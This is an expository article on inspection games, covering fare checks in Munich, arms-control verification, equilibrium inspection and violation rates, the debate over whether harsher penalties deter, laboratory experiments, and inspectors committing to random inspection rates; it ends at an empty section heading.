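# Inspection games: how often and when to check someone who may cheat

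## What an inspection game is and where the models came from

An inspection game is a mathematical model of a contest between an inspector and an inspectee. The inspector checks whether the inspectee has kept a rule but cannot check everything, and the inspectee would gain by breaking the rule unnoticed. The problem belongs to game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, because the inspectee chooses when and where to break the rule with the inspector's habits in mind. Mathematicians built the first inspection games in the early 1960s for arms control treaties. Later models cover nuclear safeguards, customs patrols, audits and fare evasion.

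In July 1997 the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that Munich's city treasurer had complained that fines from ticket inspections on the city's public transport covered only about half of the inspectors' cost. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, used the case to show why neither employing a single inspector nor checking everybody would help. With a single inspector, many passengers would ride without paying, and their fines would cover the inspector's wages, but this would hardly serve the transport authority. If the authority checked everybody, everybody would buy a ticket, and a large, expensive staff would collect no fines. Income from fines is therefore a poor guide to whether the checks work.

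The right number of checks lies somewhere in between, but the checks must also be hard to predict. If the authority can check one train in ten and always picks the 8.15, or every tenth departure, a passenger who has worked out the pattern will buy a ticket for those trains and ride free on the rest. A more complicated timetable of checks only takes longer to learn. Passengers can also learn to recognise inspectors, and Avenhaus attributes part of Munich's shortfall to habitual fare dodgers who do this before the inspectors can start work. A treaty inspector with three visits a year and ten plants to watch has the same difficulty, since a government that knows which three plants will be visited will cheat at one of the other seven. If inspectors choose at random, a potential cheater can learn only the odds of a check.

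### Strategies and equilibrium

In the simplest version of the Munich game, the inspector chooses whether to check and the passenger chooses whether to pay. Suppose, for illustration, that a ticket costs 3 euros, the fine is 60 euros, and each check costs the authority 1 euro. If the passenger pays, the authority saves 1 euro by not checking. But if the inspector does not check, the passenger saves 3 euros by not paying. A check then earns the authority 59 euros. Once the inspector checks, the passenger would rather pay 3 euros than 60, which returns them to the first case.

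A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. No pair of fixed choices in the ticket game is an equilibrium, because in each of the four combinations one player would do better by switching. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) describes the same cycle for a police inspector and a citizen tempted by crime. The equilibrium instead uses mixed strategies, in which players choose at random with fixed probabilities. For example, the inspector might check one passenger in twenty, chosen at random.

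How two such mixtures can hold each other in place is easier to see in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Imagine a state with two nuclear plants and an inspector with a single visit. The state will divert material from one plant. If it succeeds at the larger plant it gains 2 and the inspector loses 2; at the smaller plant the stake is 1; if the inspector happens to be there, neither side gains anything. A fair coin toss is random, but it is not a good strategy for the inspector, since the state will go for the larger plant every time and gain 1 on average. Suppose the inspector visits the larger plant two times in three instead. Now the state has a one-in-three chance of gaining 2 there, or a two-in-three chance of gaining 1 at the smaller plant. Both average two-thirds, so it has no reason to prefer either. The state, for its part, has to choose the larger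 plant exactly one time in three, or the inspector could do better by changing the odds. These two mixtures form the Nash equilibrium. (It may seem odd that the state goes more often to the plant with less to take. It does so because the inspector is more often at the other one.)

Most real inspection problems are not zero-sum. In Munich, the money passengers lose goes to the authority, but the cost of checking is a loss to the authority that no passenger gains. Treaty inspections are further from zero-sum. Avenhaus assumes that the inspector prefers compliance to a detected violation and a detected violation to an undetected one, and that a state is worse off being caught than complying. Both sides therefore do worse when a violation is detected than when the state complies, which affects what the inspector should aim for.

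In these models, a violation is a deliberate breach. Some passengers without a ticket have forgotten their monthly pass, and Avenhaus notes that adding them to the model does not change the results much.

The equilibrium assumes perfectly rational players who consciously randomise so as to leave the opponent indifferent, which *Finite Population Dynamics* treats as a limitation of the standard solution. People have reportedly randomised on purpose in at least one case. O'Neill (1990), in *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War*, retells an account from the 1950s of British convoys in Malaya, which faced insurgents who might either storm the convoy or snipe at it. Each day the officer in charge hid a piece of grass in one hand, a comrade picked a hand, and the result decided the convoy's formation. This single anecdote about soldiers is weak evidence of how train passengers behave.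 The assumption is doubtful mainly for the inspectee, because an inspecting authority can always draw lots if it decides to.

### Quality control, search and deterrence

Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, distinguish inspection games from factory quality control and from naval searches for submarines. In quality control nobody acts strategically. A factory can usually test every hundredth light bulb without harm, because nobody has arranged the faults to avoid the test. In an inspection game, the inspectee may have tampered with the population from which the sample is drawn to make detection less likely.

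Inspecting people who may cheat differs from inspecting machines that may break down more in the situation than in the mathematics. Diamond's 1982 model is now a standard inspection game, but it applies equally to machines if an engineer assumes that a breakdown will come at the worst possible moment.

A search game has an adversary, but the adversary breaks no rule by hiding. Avenhaus and Krieger give the example of a submarine escaping a destroyer in war. The destroyer's crew wants only to find the submarine, whereas an inspector would rather there were nothing to find, and a year of visits that turn up nothing may be the best possible result.

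By this standard the two-plant example above was a search game, because the state had no option to behave. Suppose it has that option, and faces a penalty of 2 if the inspector catches it at either plant. If the inspector visits the larger plant three times in five, a diversion there leaves the state worse off by 0.4 on average, and a diversion at the smaller plant by 0.2, so it does better to leave both plants alone. Without the penalty, no way of using the single visit would have deterred the state, since it would have lost nothing by trying.

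So detection by itself does not deter. Fred Iklé had made this point in 1960 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that worked largely for the military. He argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Ikle, 1960) that the risk of detection will not stop a potential violator who does not also fear consequences that outweigh the gains. The consequences he considered were world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military steps to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, and steps that go further.

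Arms control officials and political scientists have often complained that game theorists assume a state might cheat even after it has ratified a treaty. Avenhaus answers that one cannot show that compliance is an equilibrium without working out what the state would get by cheating. This seems right, because the assumption tests the inspection scheme and does not predict that the state will cheat. Finding numbers for the model is harder. Avenhaus and Krieger point out that if one assumes a violation and asks only how to detect it soonest, the best inspection plan depends on technical quantities such as the chance that a check exposes the violation. To judge whether the plan will deter cheating, one also needs the inspectee's gains and losses. Nobody can measure these for a government the way an engineer measures an instrument's error rate, but for passengers in Munich they are printed on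 the fare table.

### From the test ban to later treaties

The first models came out of a dispute over how many inspections a nuclear test ban should allow. The United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating the ban in the early 1960s, and according to O'Neill, the talks stalled when the Americans demanded seven inspections a year and the Soviets offered three. Seismometers register earthquakes as well as underground explosions, so an inspector with a fixed quota would have to decide at each suspicious event whether to use a visit or save it. Getting the most deterrence from each visit ought to appeal both to a government worried about cheating and to one that regarded foreign inspectors as spies. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned game-theoretic studies of the problem.

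Melvin Dresher, a RAND mathematician who had helped devise the prisoner's dilemma in 1950, gave the inspection problem a precise form in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962). His inspector may examine a fixed number of items or events within a fixed period or series. These might be products from an assembly line, under an agreement that limits military production, or seismic events, under a test ban. Dresher found the best strategies recursively, working from shorter games to longer ones. Avenhaus and Krieger think this was probably the first genuine inspection game in the open literature.

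Another mathematician, Harold Kuhn, soon extended the work to an inspectee who may want to commit several violations. He noticed that the recursive method assumes the inspector learns after every stage whether a violation took place, even at stages with no inspection. In practice, an inspector would seldom know this without inspecting. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) later found reasonable conditions under which this lack of knowledge doesn't change the inspector's best strategy.

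*A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game* (Maschler, 1966) changed the relation between the players by letting the inspector announce a mixed strategy in advance, an arrangement the later literature calls inspector leadership. The inspectee has promised to perform a duty, and the inspector may occasionally verify that it has done so. The inspectee has no matching move because it cannot reasonably threaten to break its promise. The game also dropped the requirement that one side's gain equal the other's loss.

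Later work on inspection games followed the arms control treaties. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) divides the history into three phases. From about 1961 to 1968 the subject was the test ban, and analysts concentrated on game theory and paid less attention to measurement errors. The second phase began in 1968 with the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants. The central method in this phase was material accountancy, which compares the nuclear material on a plant's books with the material actually there. Since every measurement is slightly off, analysts had to bring statistical decision theory into the models.

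The third phase ran from about 1985 to the time of writing in 1996. It covered the treaties on intermediate-range missiles, conventional forces in Europe and chemical weapons, and apparent failures of the non-proliferation system in Iraq and North Korea. Researchers were also examining where the technical and political sides of verification meet. The test ban that had started this research did not become a treaty until 1996, and Avenhaus and Krieger noted in 2020 that the treaty was still not in force because it lacked the necessary ratifications.

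Researchers meanwhile applied the mathematics to other subjects. In *On the Inspection Game*, Ferguson and Melolidakis present Dresher's problem as a zero-sum game between a customs inspector and a smuggler. *Inspection games*, by Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), surveys work on auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance as well as arms control. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying agreements to restrain AI development, lists that survey among its references.

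It is less clear how much of this reached working inspectors. For customs patrols, one of the most studied cases, Avenhaus and Krieger found no real application in the open literature, though they suspect some exist but are confidential. They consider serious applications of game theory rare in general. Nuclear safeguards are the main exception, though only some of Avenhaus and Krieger's models in that field give concrete advice, while others treat an idealised problem.

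Avenhaus and Krieger count 36 combinations of assumptions for models of inspections over time alone, some of which nobody has analysed. Anyone designing a scheme of checks faces four choices that recur across these models. The most basic is how often to check, which is what the Munich treasurer was asking. The authority must also decide whether to announce the rate and commit itself to it, as Maschler's inspector does. If it has only a limited number of visits, like the inspectors of the proposed test ban, it must decide how to spread them over the year or over a run of suspicious events. And because real checks miss some violations and sometimes raise false alarms, it needs a rule for how much to trust their results.

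## How often to inspect and how often rules are broken in a single encounter

The simplest model of how often to check has one inspector, one inspectee and one occasion. The inspectee decides whether to comply or violate, and the inspector decides whether to inspect, without either seeing the other's choice. An inspection always exposes a violation. The table gives made-up payoffs for such a game, with the inspector's first in each cell.

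| | Inspectee complies | Inspectee violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects | −1, 0 | −3, −4 |
| Inspector does not inspect | 0, 0 | −10, +1 |

The inspectee gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 4 if the inspector catches it. The penalty factor b, the loss when caught divided by the gain from an undetected violation, is therefore 4. The inspector most prefers compliance without a visit, and loses 1 by making a needless visit. Catching a violation gives the inspector −3, since the breach has already happened, but missing one is much worse.

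As in the ticket game, the players' preferences run in a circle. If the inspectee complies, the inspector prefers to save the needless visit. If there is no inspection, the inspectee gains 1 by violating. If the inspectee violates, the inspector prefers to inspect and lose 3 instead of 10. If there is an inspection, the inspectee prefers to comply and avoid losing 4. Von Stengel writes each of these four preferences as an inequality. If any of them fails, one player has a choice that is best whatever the other does. For example, if a caught violator still came out ahead of someone who complied, the inspectee would always violate.

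### Solving for the two probabilities

Let p be the probability that the inspector inspects. A violation earns the inspectee 1 with probability 1 − p and costs it 4 with probability p, which averages (1 − p) − 4p, or 1 − 5p. Compliance earns 0. If p is below 1/5, the inspectee will always violate, but then the inspector ought to inspect every time. If p is above 1/5, the inspectee will always comply, and the inspector ought not to inspect at all. Only at p = 1/5 is the inspectee indifferent, so this is the only inspection probability that can last. For any penalty factor the same reasoning gives

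p = 1/(1 + b).

The inspection probability depends only on the ratio of the penalty to the gain from a violation. If both grow tenfold, the probability stays the same.

The violation probability q is the one that makes the inspector indifferent between inspecting and staying at home. Inspecting gives the inspector −1 when the inspectee complies and −3 when it violates, an average of −(1 − q) − 3q, or −1 − 2q. Staying at home gives an average of −10q. The two are equal at q = 1/8. Compared with staying at home, inspecting leaves the inspector 1 worse off if the inspectee complies and 7 better off if it violates, so the losses and gains balance when there is one violation for every seven cases of compliance.

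Over 1,000 such encounters the inspector makes 200 visits, on average finding nothing wrong in 175 and catching a violation in 25. Another 100 violations go undetected, and in the remaining 700 encounters the inspectee complies and is not inspected. The inspector's average payoff is −1.25, and the inspectee's is 0, the same as it would get by always complying.

Each side's probability depends on the other side's payoffs. The inspector's costs do not affect p, the probability of inspection, and the penalty does not affect q, the probability of a violation.

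### Why a harsher penalty may not reduce violations

Suppose a legislature doubles the penalty, so that a caught inspectee loses 8. The inspection probability falls to 1/(1 + 8) = 1/9. The violation probability is still 1/8, because the inspector's payoff for each outcome has not changed. There are still 125 violations in 1,000 encounters, but the inspector now catches about 14 of them instead of 25. Its average payoff is still −1.25, because the extra violations it misses offset what it saves on visits.

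Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, made this result famous. He contrasted deciding whether to leave home without an umbrella when it may rain with deciding whether to speed when the police may be on patrol. Decision theory suits the first problem because it takes probabilities as given, and the chance of rain doesn't depend on who carries an umbrella. But the police take into account how many people speed when they decide whether to patrol. Tsebelis called treating a rational opponent like the weather the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, and gave examples from regulation, economic sanctions and the theory of organisations.

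His argument went against the economic analysis of crime that Gary Becker had begun in 1968. *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices* (Franckx, 2002) summarises Becker as recommending the highest possible penalties together with the lowest possible probability of catching offenders. Becker's analysis assumes that the probability of detection does not respond to what criminals do. On that assumption, p stays at 1/5 in the game above, and with the doubled penalty a violator loses 0.8 on average, so violations should stop. But they would stop only while the inspector kept up the visits. An inspector who finds only compliance has reason to cut back, and violations return once the inspection rate drops below 1/9.

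Field studies of punishment do not settle the matter. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) cites studies that found an effect of punishment on crime and others that found none, including a 2003 review of sentence severity by Doob and Webster with "accepting the null hypothesis" in its title. Tsebelis would expect the null results, but they are weak evidence for his mechanism because harsher sentences could also fail to deter crime for other reasons, for instance if offenders don't know what the sentences are.

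If penalties do not change the violation rate, the inspector's costs and rewards should. Suppose each inspection costs the inspector half a point less. Then the violation probability q falls from 1/8 to 1/16, while the inspection probability p stays at 1/5. A bonus of 8 points for each violation caught would have the same effect. In both cases, the inspectee has to violate less often to keep the inspector from inspecting every time.

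Rewarding inspectors for catches can also backfire if they can set their inspection rate first and be known to keep to it. A rate just above 1/5 would deter every violation and give the inspector an average payoff of about −0.2 per encounter. Suppose rewards raise the inspector's payoff from each catch to +40, after subtracting the harm from the violation. At a rate just below 1/5, the inspectee always violates, and the inspector gains 40 about one time in five and loses 10 otherwise, for an average of roughly 0. This is better than −0.2, so the inspector will choose a rate slightly too low to deter violations and keep collecting rewards. With these numbers, this happens only if the reward is very large, bringing the payoff from a catch above 39. But the reward then increases violations, whereas it reduced them when both sides chose at the same time.

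### What the result depends on

If the penalty is so small that a caught violator still profits, everybody violates. Raising it just enough to make being caught worse than complying lowers the probability of a violation from 1 to 1/8, but larger penalties don't lower it any more.

The claim also assumes that the inspector gets nothing from the penalty. In Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), *Inspection and crime prevention*, the inspector keeps the fine, and the equilibrium violation rate falls as the fine rises. The same is true of Munich's ticket inspections. In the earlier example with a 60-euro fine, the authority checks one passenger in 20, and one passenger in 60 doesn't pay. If the fine rises to 120 euros, the authority checks one passenger in 40, and one in 120 doesn't pay. So Tsebelis's result fits a police force whose fines go to the treasury better than it fits a transport company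 that keeps them.

A more basic objection is that the inspector may not be free to inspect less. Suppose a statute or a fixed budget holds the inspection rate at one in seven. With a penalty of 4, the inspectee gains 2/7 on average from a violation and will always violate. With a penalty of 8, it loses 2/7 on average and will always comply. The penalty then determines whether the inspectee violates, as Becker would have said. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, made the corresponding point about timing, that the result no longer holds when the authority moves first and sticks to its policy. How much the result applies to a given police force or tax office depends on whether its managers can cut inspections when they find few violations. Many of them probably can, though perhaps not quickly.

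Hirshleifer and Rasmusen also objected to the all-or-nothing choices. If criminals can commit any amount of crime and the police can spend any amount of effort, both may settle on a definite amount that responds to the penalty. They compared the two-option game to a shop that sells apples only in lots of fifty. A customer may still buy none when the price falls, but might buy two or three if apples were sold singly. They also found that, even with all-or-nothing choices, a change in the penalty has no effect only if it is small enough. Tsebelis replied in 1993 with a model in which large changes have no effect either, and attributed their finding to the shape of their payoff functions.

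Franckx examined the case in between, with several levels of compliance and an agency that cannot commit itself to an inspection rate. Suppose a factory can spend 10 on filters, as the law requires, or 6, or nothing. The fine is 20 for spending 6 and 40 for spending nothing. An inspection costs the agency 1, and the agency gains 2 from catching a factory that spent 6 and 4 from catching one that spent nothing. Franckx assumes that the agency does not receive the fines. The gain might be better career prospects for its staff. In equilibrium the agency inspects one time in four, and the factory spends nothing one time in four and otherwise complies.

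If the larger fine rises from 40 to 45, only the inspection rate changes, as Tsebelis would predict. If it rises to 60, the factory's behavior changes too. The agency could deter the factory from spending nothing by inspecting one time in six, but at that rate the half measure would be cheaper for the factory than full compliance. In the new equilibrium, the factory complies fully half the time and takes the half measure the other half, and the agency inspects one time in five. The fines determine which options the factory mixes between, and the agency's costs and benefits determine how often the factory chooses each. Each side of the dispute is therefore partly right, and this version seems the most useful for a regulator, who usually deals with firms that comply to varying degrees.

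Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis (1990), in *Crime and Punishment*, debated whether a model of a single encounter between two people is enough. Bianco wanted a repeated game. Rauhut and Junker mention Bianco's suggestion that the inspectee might make a deal with the inspector not to commit a crime. The inspectee would naturally ask for fewer inspections in return. In the game above, a deal under which the inspectee always complies and the inspector never inspects would be worth 1.25 per encounter to the inspector. It would be worth nothing to the inspectee, who averages 0 with or without the deal and could still get 1 by cheating. The inspector also couldn't enforce the deal by threatening more inspections, because a compliant inspectee gets 0 even under constant inspection. A lasting deal would have to offer the inspectee something more, such as an occasional violation that the inspector overlooks.

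### Populations that learn

The solution's reliance on exact indifference is harder to defend. An inspectee who knows that p is 1/5 does equally well by violating always, never or one time in eight, so its own payoff gives it no reason to choose 1/8.

One solution is to read q as the share of a population that violates. If one person in eight violates and the other seven comply, the inspector faces the same odds and nobody has to randomise. Kolokoltsov and colleagues use this idea to build an evolutionary game between many individuals and a single inspector. The individuals look at how others are doing and gradually switch to whatever earns more, without working out the best strategy. With the payoffs above, the number of violators would grow while the inspection rate was below 1/5 and shrink while it was above. If the inspector in turn reacts only to the current number of violators, the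 two rates cycle around the equilibrium.

Rauhut and Junker simulated something close to this with 1,000 inspectees and 1,000 inspectors over 1,000 rounds. The agents had no information about their opponents' payoffs. Inspectees tracked how often they had met an inspection, and inspectors tracked how often they had met a crime. Each agent then chose the action that would give it the highest payoff if that frequency continued. The crime and inspection rates swung widely, but their averages came close to the equilibrium values. So for the equilibrium to describe people on average, they need to respond accurately to their own experience, but they don't need to calculate anybody's indifference point.

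The results change again when the inspector plans ahead. Andreozzi (2010), in *Inspection games with long-run inspectors*, analyses a single inspector with a long horizon who faces a population of would-be criminals with short horizons and limited rationality. The inspector must solve an optimal control problem, choosing a whole path of inspection over time while allowing for its effect on later crime. Kolokoltsov and colleagues also consider a forward-looking inspector. In the example, such an inspector would not relax as soon as violators fell to one in eight, because inspecting now also means fewer violators later. At any given inspection rate above 1/5, a harsher penalty makes violators disappear faster. Tsebelis's conclusion does not carry over to this setting without further argument.

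### What people do in the laboratory

Rauhut and Junker tested the prediction about penalties at the University of Leipzig, with 196 subjects and real money. The subjects first earned money by answering quiz questions. Half then played as inspectees and half as inspectors for 30 rounds. In every round the computer formed new groups of two inspectees, who could steal from each other, and two inspectors, each responsible for one inspectee. A thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. An inspection cost 5 points and earned the inspector 10 if it uncovered a theft.

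The penalty was 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half. It rose after 15 rounds in one version of the experiment and fell in the other. Since thieves kept the 5 points they had stolen, a caught thief lost 1 point overall under the mild penalty and 20 under the harsh one, so the penalty factor b was 0.2 or 4. The formula 1/(1 + b) then gives inspection rates of 83% and 20%. The theft rate should be 50% under both penalties, because the inspectors' costs and rewards did not change. The table shows the observed figures as ranges containing the middle half of the round-by-round averages.

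| | Penalty of 6 | Penalty of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection, equilibrium | 83% | 20% |
| Inspection, observed (penalty rose) | 48–56% | 31–40% |
| Inspection, observed (penalty fell) | 54–64% | 42–56% |
| Theft, equilibrium | 50% | 50% |
| Theft, observed (penalty rose) | 54–66% | 33–46% |
| Theft, observed (penalty fell) | 64–72% | 44–52% |

The inspectors did inspect less when the penalty was harsher, which Becker's analysis does not predict. But they cut back far less than they should have, and theft fell clearly. The penalty affected theft more than it affected inspection.

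Under the mild penalty, inspectors checked less often than in equilibrium, at a rate of 55%, so a theft gained 1.7 points on average. Under the harsh penalty, they checked more often than in equilibrium, at a rate of 40%, and a theft lost 5 points. People stole more when theft was profitable, so they were clearly responding to their situation, but a perfectly calculating thief would have stolen every time under the mild penalty and never under the harsh one.

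Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters crime because people's rationality is limited. They compared the results with two kinds of simulated agent. When random noise affected only the agents' estimates of what their opponents would do, no amount of it reproduced the observed combinations of theft and inspection. When the noise affected the whole decision, a mixture of about half noise and half calculation fitted well. This model describes the behaviour better than it explains it because, as Rauhut and Junker acknowledge, the simulation results depend on the kind of noise they chose, and a model that is half noise leaves room for many other causes, such as reluctance to steal or anger at having been robbed.

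In *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, Rauhut (2009) also found that a harsher penalty reduced both inspection and theft. Rauhut compared the subjects with a learning model called fictitious play, in which players respond to how often their opponents have chosen each action, and found that people learned only slowly. Slow learning might explain some of the gap, since subjects played only 15 rounds at each penalty. The experiment also had 196 subjects, divided into the same roles, so it would be unwise to count the two papers as independent confirmation.

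Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014) compared penalties with rewards in *Encouraging Compliance*. They began from the prediction that fines for violators reduce violations, while bonuses for people who comply increase them. The prediction about bonuses follows from the inspector's indifference between inspecting and not inspecting. If an employer has to pay a bonus whenever an inspection finds a worker working hard, inspections become more expensive, so the employer will tolerate more shirking before it is worth inspecting. A fine has the opposite effect if the employer collects it, as in the Munich case.

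*Bankers, beware*, a 2011 briefing from the Nottingham School of Economics, describes the experiment, in which more than 100 volunteers played employers and workers in random pairs over multiple rounds. The worker chose high or low effort while the employer chose whether to inspect. In some treatments inspected workers received a bonus for high effort, and in others they paid a fine for low effort. Compared with a treatment that had neither, fines cut shirking by almost half, while bonuses slightly increased it because employers inspected less. Employers and workers together earned almost 19% more with fines than with bonuses, though workers earned less with fines than without them.

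Both effects went in the direction the equilibrium predicts, so these results support the theory better than the Leipzig experiments did. The comparison is not quite fair, however, because a worker who simply dislikes fines will also shirk less when faced with them. The result for fines is therefore weak evidence of strategic reasoning. The bonus result is stronger evidence because, contrary to common sense, a bonus for hard work did not produce more of it, for the reason the model gives.

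In another experiment, Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues let employers decide whether to punish or reward after seeing the payoffs from a round. Punishments and rewards reduced shirking equally well when employers could use them only after an inspection, but rewards worked better when no inspection was required. In that case, employers who could use both relied mainly on rewards. One likely reason is that such rewards do not make inspections more expensive.

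## Committing in advance to a random inspection rate

In the games so far, both sides have had to choose without knowing what the other would do. In Maschler's 1966 model, the inspector moves first by announcing an inspection probability, then uses a random device, such as a roulette wheel, to decide each time whether to inspect. The inspectee knows the probability but not the outcome of each draw.

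### Why the inspectee complies

In the earlier example, the inspector loses 1 by making a needless visit, 3 when it catches a violation and 10 when it misses one. The inspectee gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 4 when caught. If the inspector must keep to the rate p it announces, the inspectee only needs to compare compliance, which yields 0, with a violation, which yields 1 − 5p on average.

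| Announced rate | Inspectee's best reply | Inspector's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | violate | −10 |
| 10% | violate | −9.3 |
| 19% | violate | −8.67 |
| 21% | comply | −0.21 |
| 30% | comply | −0.3 |
| 100% | comply | −1 |

The inspector's payoff jumps by more than 8 as the rate passes 1/5. Beyond that, extra visits only add to the inspector's costs. The best rate to announce is therefore 1/5 or slightly above, the same rate as in the game without commitment.

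With commitment, the inspector still makes about 200 visits in 1,000 encounters. But its total loss falls from 1,250, of which 1,000 comes from missed violations, to 200, all from needless visits. Its average payoff therefore rises from −1.25 to −0.2, while the inspectee's stays at 0.

Von Stengel proves the general result for games in which the two sides' preferences run in a circle, as they do here. The inspector must also be better off, at the equilibrium inspection rate, when the inspectee complies than when it violates. In the example, compliance gives the inspector −0.2 and violation gives it −8.6. The payoff without commitment, −1.25, is an average of the two, with weights of seven eighths on compliance and one eighth on violation, and commitment removes the violation term.

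The condition fails for an inspector that gains so much from each catch that it would rather announce a rate slightly too low to deter anyone. It also fails in zero-sum games, because a rate that leaves the inspectee indifferent leaves the inspector indifferent too. For example, publishing its odds of two in three would neither help nor hurt the inspector with one visit, two nuclear plants and no penalty to impose, because the state would still gain two-thirds on average.

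At exactly 1/5 the inspectee is indifferent between complying and violating. Maschler simply assumed that an indifferent inspectee would do what suits the inspector, which here means complying. Later authors justified this by showing that an equilibrium exists only if the inspectee complies at 1/5. If it violated at that rate, the inspector would announce 20.1% instead and lose almost nothing, but 20.01% would be better still, and so on, so there would be no best rate to announce.

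A real inspector should still announce a rate somewhat above the calculated minimum, because inspecting too little is much worse for the inspector than inspecting too much. Suppose a caught violator actually loses 3 instead of 4. The inspectee will then violate at any rate below 25%, and an inspector who has announced 20% gets −8.6. If 20% would have been enough, an inspector who announces 30% gets −0.3 instead of −0.2.

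### The temptation to stop inspecting

Suppose the inspectee believes the announcement and complies. When the roulette wheel lands on a visit, the inspector already knows that it will find nothing and that going will lower its payoff by 1, so it would do better to skip this visit and every other one. An inspectee who foresees this will not believe the announcement, and the players return to one violation in eight encounters. The commitment problem is that the inspector wants a reputation for inspecting, but once it has that reputation, it would rather not make the visits.

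*Relational enforcement* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2024) introduces its model with the history of the Boeing 737 MAX, which looks like a case of this. From the early 2000s the US Federal Aviation Administration saved money by letting manufacturers certify more and more of their own work. By 2018 Boeing was certifying nearly all of its own work, and it compromised safety by rushing the 737 MAX's development. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, and congressional investigators largely blamed insufficient oversight. The case fits the theory, but a regulator might also cut inspections because its budget shrinks or it trusts a company too much.

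Khalil (1997), in *Auditing Without Commitment*, analyzed how a contract changes when the party that may audit cannot promise to do so. A longer version of the model first appeared in the dissertation *Essays on Information Gathering in Principal-Agent Contracts* (1991). A buyer orders goods from a supplier whose cost per unit is either low or high, and only the supplier knows which. The contract sets a quantity and a payment for each case, so a low-cost supplier can pretend to have high costs and collect the larger payment per unit. After delivery, the buyer can pay for an audit that reveals the true cost. A supplier caught overstating its cost recovers only its actual cost and pays the buyer a penalty.

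Earlier models let the buyer commit to audit probabilities in the contract. The supplier then always told the truth, and the buyer went on paying for audits that could not find a lie. Khalil removes this commitment, so the buyer audits only if it expects an audit to be worth its cost, which requires some suppliers to lie. In the best contract that uses audits, suppliers sometimes lie and the buyer sometimes audits.

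Suppose a unit costs the supplier either 1 or 2, and the high-cost contract is for 10 units at a total price of 20. An honest high-cost supplier breaks even, while a low-cost supplier who claims high costs gains 10. The penalty is also 10, so the penalty factor b is 1, and the buyer audits 1/(1 + b), or half, of the high-cost claims. An audit costs 5, and exposing a false claim is worth 20 to the buyer, who saves 10 and collects 10, so audits break even when a quarter of these claims are false. If the contract is instead for 15 units at a total price of 30, lying gains the supplier 15 and exposing the lie is worth 25 to the buyer. The buyer then audits three in five high-cost claims, and one in five is false.

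The larger order reduces lying because it gives the buyer a stronger reason to check. Khalil finds that the buyer therefore orders more from a high-cost supplier than it would if it knew the supplier's costs. If the buyer could commit to an audit rate, it would order less than it would if it knew those costs, and it would audit less often than it does without commitment. Commitment leaves the inspection rate unchanged in the simpler inspection game because the stakes are fixed, whereas Khalil's buyer also sets the stakes through the size of the order. As the penalty grows large, both cheating and auditing approach zero. This differs from Tsebelis's result because the buyer keeps the penalty, as the transport authority in Munich does.

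### Making the promise credible

Khalil points out that a promised probability between zero and one is hard to verify. Suppose an inspector promises a rate of one in five and secretly halves it. Over 20 encounters, it will make about two visits instead of four. But an honest inspector has roughly a one-in-five chance of making two visits or fewer, so the low count is weak evidence of a broken promise. Over 200 encounters, 20 visits instead of 40 would be very hard to attribute to chance, but the inspector would already have saved money for a long time.

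A public draw avoids this problem. After the inspectee has made its choice, both sides could watch someone draw a ball from an urn with one white ball and four black ones, and the inspector would have to visit if the ball was white. Anyone could then see if the inspector skipped even one visit. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty might specify an overall inspection frequency and a public randomising device instead of a fixed number of visits. With a fixed number spread over many periods, the inspector's commitment keeps the inspectee compliant only while visits remain. Someone must still object when the inspector ignores the draw. The inspectee is unlikely to, since few people complain about too few inspections, so a court, a treaty partner or the public needs to hold the inspector to it.

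An inspector responsible for many inspectees can instead promise a number of visits. If it must visit 200 of 1,000 factories each year and publish the results, outsiders can count the visits, while each factory still faces a one-in-five chance of being inspected. Achim and Knoepfle cite the US Environmental Protection Agency, whose public database covered more than 44,000 facilities inspected in the year to April 2021. A fixed budget has a similar effect if the inspector cannot spend the money on anything else, because skipping a visit then saves no money. Neither arrangement determines which factories are visited, so an inspector could meet its quota by going to the nearest ones, and the distant ones would soon notice that they were not being inspected.

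Melumad and Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, study this difficulty for a government that audits income tax. The public can verify only aggregate features of the audit policy, not how the government allocates the audit budget in detail. If the government keeps control and commits itself to the aggregates, it cannot do as well as it could with full commitment. It can do as well if it hands the decisions to a manager and ties the manager's pay to the same aggregates. This is surprising because delegation gives nobody new information. It works because the government would like to change its plan once the tax returns are in, whereas the manager keeps doing what the pay scheme rewards.

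Large bonuses for catches can backfire, as noted earlier, and so can paying an agency for each visit. Achim and Knoepfle note that the agency will skip visits if the payment is below their true cost and make too many if it is above. Outsourcing all oversight moves the temptation to the contractor. Achim and Knoepfle think it is better for one body to decide on audits and another to carry them out, as in German banking supervision, where the European Central Bank or the financial regulator BaFin schedules audits and the Bundesbank conducts them. The body that decides on an audit does not bear its cost, so it has no reason to cancel it. I expect this would fail if both bodies answered to the same minister and the minister wanted to save money.

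In Pollrich's *Mediated audits* (2017), the inspector does not commit in advance to an inspection rate. The inspectee reports to a mediator, who selects a contract at random. The inspector sees the contract but not the report, so the mediator can adjust how much the inspector learns before it decides whether an audit is worthwhile.

### A long relationship

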